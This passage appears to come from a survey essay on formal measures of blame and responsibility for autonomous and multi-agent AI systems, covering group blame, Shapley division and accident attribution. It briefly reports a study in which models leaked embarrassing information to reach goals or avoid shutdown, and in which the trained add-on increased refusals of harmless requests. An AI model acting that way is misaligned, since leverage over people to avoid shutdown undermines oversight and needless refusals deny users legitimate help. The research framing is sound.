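Anthropic's constitution for Claude also suggests considering everyone who might plausibly send the same message, which amounts to choosing a policy. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a question would use the answer to hurt somebody, and half of those would find the answer elsewhere. The probability difference for answering is then 0.0005. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the injury would be and how much the other 999 people would lose if they got no answer. The constitution gives no exchange rate like N for weighing these. It relies on Claude's judgement, except for a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the benefits. The formula can't express such absolute prohibitions, as explained earlier.

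In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested how well training on the constitution carries over to other models. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on the constitution, and a similar number based on a handbook that covered careful work but not ethics. They trained a small add-on for a language model on each set, then subtracted the second add-on from the first to isolate the effect of the values.

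The main results are for a model with 4 billion parameters. With the combined add-on, the model resisted about 30 percentage points more of the multi-message attempts to extract harmful help. In simulated office work, where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the add-on almost eliminated leaks. It also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. An operator can adjust the add-on's strength, and turning it up makes the model more resistant to misuse but less helpful. Adjusting the strength resembles changing N, except that it changes how cautious the model is in general and doesn't specify how much the model should give up to avoid a particular harm.

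None of these tests measures cost-sensitive blame. Lowet and Kurzeja count leaks, harmful answers and refusals, but they don't vary the cost of avoiding a harm while keeping its probability and severity fixed. A test could do this by asking an agent to clear out a shared drive where one folder has a 2% chance of being the only copy of somebody's work. In different versions of the test, checking with the owner could take a minute, take an hour or make the user miss a deadline. The experimenters could record how often the agent checks, and how much it blames another agent that didn't check. Comparing the two would show whether the agent gives the cost of checking the same weight in its own choices as in its judgements of others.

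### How errors in the model become errors in blame

Blame depends on the difference between two probabilities, so small errors in estimating them can have a large effect when they are close. At the second crossing discussed earlier, keeping speed had a risk of 0.010 and slowing had a risk of 0.008. If each estimate can be off by up to 10%, the difference could be from 0.0002 to 0.0038. At the first crossing, where slowing had a risk of 0.002, the same errors give a range from 0.0068 to 0.0092.

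Taking the maximum over alternatives biases the degree of blame upwards when the risk estimates contain errors. Suppose an agent has ten alternatives that are all exactly as risky as what it did and have the same cost, so its degree of blame should be 0. If each estimated difference in risk is equally likely to be 0.001 too high or too low, at least one will almost certainly be too high, and the agent will get a degree of 0.001. Adding more alternatives makes it more likely that the agent will be wrongly blamed.

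Missing variables can reverse a comparison. Suppose half of all crossings are busy, and that these are the true risks:

| | Busy crossing | Quiet crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Slow | 0.0036 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

Human drivers slow at 95% of busy crossings and 5% of quiet ones. Their records show a higher injury rate when they slowed (0.0034) than when they kept their speed (0.0028), because they mostly slowed where it was dangerous. If nobody recorded whether the crossing was busy, a program would calculate that slowing raises the risk of injury, and it would give a vehicle no blame for keeping its speed. When that variable is recorded, Hammond and Belle's averaging over contexts gives the correct rates, 0.002 for slowing and 0.010 for keeping speed.

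Teng and colleagues tested their program on a similar problem, simulating three cars that often made the same choice because of a hidden shared preference. Only two of the six possible influences between the cars were real. When those two were weak, the program detected one in 95% of cases and the other in 91%, but it also reported two false influences, one in 68% of cases and the other in 57%. When it made no allowance for hidden preferences, it often reported all four false ones. A false influence gives weight to risks that one car supposedly imposes on another, so the wrong car may have to change its driving. Teng and colleagues also warn that errors build up as the program predicts further ahead, and that generating more futures doesn't correct a biased model.

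Learning costs from behaviour is particularly risky for a measure of blame. The more often drivers neglect a precaution, the less blame a vehicle gets for neglecting it too, even though pedestrians face the same danger. Suppose a program uses Hammond and Belle's method to infer utilities from drivers who slow at the blind crossing 19 times for every time they stop. It assigns slowing 19 times the utility of stopping. If slowing has a utility of 1, stopping has a utility of about 0.05, and with N = 1 the mitigation factor for not stopping is also about 0.05. The degree of blame for slowing is then 0.0015 × 0.05, or about 0.00008, compared with 0.0015 if drivers stopped as often as they slowed.

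## Several agents: group blame and its division

Friedenberg and Halpern use a version of the tragedy of the commons to show where the single-agent measure fails. One hundred fishermen live by a lake, and if ten or more of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten of the others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. No fisherman could have changed the outcome much, so each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0. Judging him by what he ought to have believed doesn't raise it, because his prediction was correct.

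As a group, though, they could have saved the fish. Groups of machines may cause similar problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for more work on questions including moral responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single AI system causes.

### What the group could have done

To score the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern ask how the group could have coordinated. The fishermen might lobby for a legal limit on catches, install sensors to monitor each other, or go on a boat trip that makes them feel responsible for the lake. Modelling all of this in detail may be impossible, so they represent each way of coordinating only by its result, a new probability distribution over what everyone will do, and assign each one a cost. The cost covers both the coordination and the actions that follow.

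With E for the distribution as things stood and E′ for one that the group could have brought about,

group blame = max over E′ of max(0, P(φ under E) − P(φ under E′)) × (N − extra cost of E′) / N.

This is the single-agent formula with distributions in place of actions. Adding members never lowers a group's blame, because the larger group can do anything the smaller one could.

Suppose sensors would cut each fisherman's chance of overfishing to 5%, independently of the others. The probability that ten or more overfish would then fall from almost 1 to about 0.03. If N is 10,000 and the sensors cost 2,000, the group's degree of blame is about 0.78. If organising the scheme costs 9,900, perhaps because no two fishermen speak the same language, the degree of blame is only about 0.01. These results depend on whether the fishermen could have paid for the sensors, not on whether they would have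 wanted to.

### The Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. The calculation adds agents to a coordinated effort one at a time. Each new member may increase the group's blame, because the larger group could have done more. An agent's share is the average increase it brings across every order in which the agents could join.

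With M agents in total and gb for group blame, agent j's degree is

db(j) = Σ [(|G| − 1)! × (M − |G|)! / M!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

where the sum runs over every group G that contains j, and |G| is the number of agents in G. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which j joins immediately after the other members of G.

They justify this choice with three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the individual degrees add up to the blame of the whole group.
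- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents doesn't change anyone's degree.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, its degree in the first scenario is at least as high.

H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. With only one agent, the formula gives Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original degree of blame.

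This division helps with the two assassins who shoot at the same moment, each certain that the other will hit. Suppose they could have agreed to hold their fire at no cost. Neither could have saved the victim alone, but together they could, so each gets a degree of ½ instead of 0. The division also stops bunglers, who hit half the time, from ranking as more to blame than professionals, who hit 99% of the time. Two bunglers get 0.375 each, and two professionals get about 0.50 each. A bungler with a professional partner gets about 0.25, up from 0.005 under the single-agent formula.

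The fishermen are a harder case. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so if all 100 men are alike, none can have a degree above 0.01. If the group's degree is 0.78, each fisherman gets 0.0078, while one man who could have saved the fish by himself at the same cost would get 0.78. It is hard to believe that a fisherman's conduct becomes a hundred times less blameworthy because 99 others did the same.

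### A committee that fails to pass a bill

In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone agrees that it should pass, but members may benefit from voting no if it passes anyway, for example by pleasing their constituents. Five vote no, and the bill fails.

One of the five believed that each of her six colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that if *n* members applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, every colleague's chance would rise by 5*n* percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's degree of blame is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073.

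Friedenberg and Halpern don't say which N they used, but N = 5,000 reproduces their figures. The group's best option is for all seven to apply pressure without her changing her vote. This raises the probability that the bill passes from 0.544 to 0.998 at a cost of 700, so the group's degree of blame is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390.

If changing her vote had cost 500 instead of 2,000, applying pressure would still have been the best option for the full committee, so the group's degree would not change. Her own degree would rise to about 0.120, because in smaller groups her vote would have been worth changing. The table shows how much she adds to the group's blame for each number of colleagues who joined before her. In the last column, her cost is 2,000 again, but the effect of pressure is reduced to 3 percentage points per member.

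| Colleagues who joined before her | Own vote costs 2,000 | Own vote costs 500 | Weaker pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Average (her degree) | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.079 |
| Group's degree | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.317 |

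Weaker pressure lowers the group's blame because the group could have achieved less, but raises hers. With strong pressure, six colleagues can bring the probability of passing to 0.984 without her, so she can add almost nothing. With weaker pressure they reach only 0.875, so her help still matters. But members' blame doesn't always rise when the group is less effective. If pressure works as well as before but costs 150 per member, the group's degree of blame falls to 0.361 and hers to 0.068.

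A member with the same beliefs who voted *yes* gets 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate each member's degree from that member's own beliefs, so these figures don't add up to the committee's total blame. Under the first member's beliefs, each of her colleagues has a degree of about 0.053, including the two who voted *yes*. An investigator who wants to divide the blame for the failed vote has to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

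### Does blame divide?

Efficiency requires that the group's blame divide among its members without remainder. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper argued that this isn't always possible. He compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a definite amount of it. The Shapley formula would give each ingredient a number whether or not the numbers meant anything, so it doesn't answer Cooper. His objection is weaker for the fishermen, who all did the same thing, than for agents whose different mistakes caused harm only in combination.

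Courts don't always divide responsibility either. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the defendants, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think the rule probably reflects concerns other than blame, rather than a view that each defendant is fully to blame. For instance, it protects a victim when one of the defendants has disappeared or has no money, and the defendants' shares of blame can still matter when they divide the damages among themselves. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite work by Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage each person does depends on what earlier people did. The results seemed to fit some existing case law.

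A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate the cost of coordination reliably. In the lake example, changing this cost alone moved the group's degree of blame from 0.78 to 0.01. Engineers may find it easier to estimate for machines, since they can test what it takes for two vehicles to exchange messages, and a manufacturer can coordinate its whole fleet with a software update. But a company could deliberately raise this cost by choosing a radio protocol that its competitors' vehicles can't use.

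### Coalitions that knew how to prevent the harm

Naumov and Tao's definition of blame, which an earlier section applied to a single driver, also covers coalitions. A coalition is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the coalition's members had a joint action they knew would prevent it. The action must work whatever agents outside the coalition do, in every situation the members could not rule out by pooling what they knew.

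Any 91 of the 100 fishermen could have guaranteed the survival of the fish by holding back, because only nine would have been left to overfish. A group of 90 could not have guaranteed it. So no single fisherman is blamable, but every coalition of 91 or more is. The logic has no degrees of blame and no rule for dividing blame among a coalition's members.

It also ignores the cost of coordinating. In Naumov and Tao's example, a driver has to accelerate to avoid a truck but doesn't know its speed. Suppose a passenger knows the speed but can't reach the pedals. Neither is blamable alone, but the pair is, because between them they know what to do. They are blamable together even if the passenger has no time to speak. In Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, the cost of coordinating within half a second could be high enough to remove nearly all of the pair's blame.

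Naumov and Tao give nine axioms for knowledge and blame and prove that, together with ordinary propositional logic and a rule about knowledge, these are enough to derive every statement that is true in all such games. One axiom says that if part of a coalition is blamable, so is the whole. They think this matches ordinary English, in which a headline writer can blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that all millennials dislike it. Another axiom covers two coalitions with no members in common. If each knew how to prevent a different accident and at least one happens, the two coalitions together are blamable for the fact that there was an accident, since they could have carried out both plans.

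A further axiom requires a blamable coalition to have known beforehand that it would be blamable if the outcome occurred. A fleet of vehicles could then check before acting whether it would be blamable for an accident, provided the vehicles had actually shared their information. But the fleet is blamable only if it could have guaranteed that the accident would not happen so, like Cao and Naumov's limit on sacrifice, the definition excuses agents who could only have made an accident much less likely.

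### Blame for a series of decisions

Agents that work together often make many decisions, each of which affects the later ones. To handle this, the traffic program CARGO, described earlier, estimated how much risk each car imposed on the others. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead compares several ways of dividing the reward a team loses by performing badly.

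They model the team as a multi-agent Markov decision process. In each state every agent chooses an action, and the combination determines the team's reward and the probabilities of the next state. J(π) is the expected total reward under the joint policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The amount to divide is

Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy).

For a group S, Δ_S is how much the team would have gained if the members of S had switched to their best policies while everyone else kept theirs. Burdens such as delay or effort count only to the extent that they lower the reward, so there is no separate N.

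Triantafyllou and colleagues consider these methods, among others:

- *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing its own policy alone.
- The *Shapley value* works as before, with Δ_S in place of group blame.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages what an agent adds to each group of other agents, giving every group equal weight.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, divides each Δ_S equally among the members of S whose policies make a difference to at least one group, then averages over all the groups.

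One of their test environments has four agents moving through a graph. At each step, every agent goes to the upper or lower level, and the team is rewarded if at least *m* agents choose the lower one. All four always choose the upper one. The definitions imply the following totals, as proportions of Δ.

| Agents needed (*m*) | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
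| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution assigns no blame when two agents have to change together to avoid the loss, as in the fishermen's case. The Banzhaf index sometimes assigns more total blame than the loss. Only the Shapley value always assigns blame that adds up to the whole loss, so it seems the best choice.

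However, the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for doing better. Suppose two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle, and the second is carrying urgent orders. The team's reward depends on both robots' actions.

| | Second robot goes | Second robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes | 0 | 2 |
| First robot waits | 10 | 1 |

The first robot never waits, so the best the second can do is wait, which raises the reward from 0 to 2. Yet waiting also raises the second robot's Shapley share of the blame from 1 to 4. Once it waits, neither robot can improve the reward by changing its policy alone, so they share the remaining loss of 8 equally. By contrast, waiting lowers the second robot's blame from 2 to 0 under marginal contribution and from 2.3 to 1.3 under average participation.

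The missing property, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity, is that an agent's blame should not rise when it adopts a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do. They prove that no method can have this property and also divide exactly Δ, treat equivalent agents equally and give no blame to agents who make no difference. Average participation leaves part of Δ unassigned, but this lets it satisfy a weaker version of the property, which applies when the change of policy doesn't affect which agents can make a difference.

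One test of this used two agents controlling the same vehicle-like actor in a grid. One agent steers, and the other can override it at a cost. The second agent's blame should be lowest when it has an accurate model of the first agent's mistakes. Marginal contribution and average participation gave this result, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. A company that used Shapley shares to evaluate its monitoring software could therefore penalise the software for adapting to an unreliable driver.

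Investigators usually have to estimate the agents' policies from records. In the experiments, using a single best estimate typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence, although this leaves some of the blame unassigned. They name this principle after William Blackstone, the jurist who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

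### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) give each agent its own reward and include its share of responsibility in what it tries to maximise. Their model is a concurrent stochastic game, in which all the agents act at once and the next state depends partly on chance. An agent's strategy gives the probability of each action in each state, regardless of what happened earlier.

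To divide responsibility for an outcome, they calculate v(A) for every group A. This is how low everyone else could make the probability of the outcome if the members of A kept their actual strategies. An agent's degree of responsibility, D, is its Shapley share of v.

In their example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow, and neither brakes. If they had tried to stop, vehicle 1 would have failed with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6.

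| Vehicles that keep their actual strategy | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The degrees are

D₁ = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

D₂ = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The two degrees of responsibility add up to 0.88, because neither vehicle is responsible for the 0.12 that would have remained if both had braked. Vehicle 1 gets more because it was better able to stop. That seems fair if the snow or the road caused the difference. But if vehicle 1's brakes had been as bad as vehicle 2's, its degree would have fallen to 0.32, so a manufacturer could halve its vehicle's responsibility by fitting worse brakes.

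Each agent then maximises

expected reward − λ × D,

where λ is the weight it gives to responsibility. Mu and Najib look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. They prove that a program can find these, when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states, using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The running time could still be very long. They also extend a formal language so that a program can check requirements such as an upper limit on an agent's responsibility.

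The paper's worked equilibrium gives vehicle 1 no responsibility however it drives, which contradicts the 0.64 above, so the following results use the definition instead. Suppose that braking reduces either vehicle's reward by 1 unit and that the crash affects the vehicles' choices only through responsibility.

| Weight on responsibility (λ) | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
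| Below 1.56 | Drives on | Drives on | 1 |
| 1.56 to 12.5 | Brakes | Drives on | 0.2 |
| Above 12.5 | Brakes | Brakes | 0.12 |

Cost appears only in the reward, so the vehicles don't count it twice. But dividing responsibility can make the penalty too weak. If vehicle 2 drives on, braking by vehicle 1 reduces the probability of a crash by 0.8, but reduces vehicle 1's responsibility by only 0.64. Suppose a crash is as bad as 1.4 units of delay, so the designers set λ to 1.4. Then neither vehicle brakes and the total loss is 1.4, although braking by vehicle 1 would reduce the expected total loss to 1 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. Penalizing each vehicle for the full difference it could make would solve this, but that measure, marginal contribution, fails when agents have to change together.

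### Attribution after the event

All of these calculations require knowing what the agents did. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system that records what agents tell each other and uses the record to work out who was responsible for an accident. It could be used in a factory where language models give instructions to robots. Every message carries its author's cryptographic signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have. The system seals the messages in a record that nobody can alter without detection.

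After an accident, Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition and reruns the events without each cause to check that the accident would not have happened. It measures each agent's responsibility with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, so two commands that were each sufficient for the accident get ½ each. An instruction that a supervisor should have sent but didn't can also be a cause.

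The final verdict has the four parts of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and harm. An agent is culpable only if it both broke a registered duty and helped to cause the outcome. This protects agents from being framed. For example, an insider could program one robot to do damage whenever it receives a harmless message from another. The message would then be a genuine cause of the damage. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, the framed agent always had a causal responsibility of 1, but Audita never found it culpable.

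Du and Chen also tested Audita on language models that solve school mathematics problems as a team, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
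| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen define the correct degrees using Chockler and Halpern's measure and the registered duties, both of which Audita also uses. A different theory of responsibility would make the Shapley value look better. With the smallest language model, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita even by Du and Chen's standard, 0.041 against 0.111. Another test, on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, depends less on how degrees are measured. Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed them to name none.

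The evidence for physical accidents comes entirely from simulations. Audita also requires systems that engineers can rerun exactly, and it can't detect influence that bypasses the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, the results omitted about 0.16 of the responsibility, though they didn't assign too much to any agent. The search for causes takes about a second with eight interacting candidates and about a minute with fourteen.

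Audita doesn't take into account the cost of avoiding the accident. If the registered duty is to stop the production line whenever a person enters the area, the cost of stopping it doesn't excuse a failure to do so. Somebody has to make that trade-off in advance when setting the duty, as with the parameters of RSS. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and left the causal facts alone, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.
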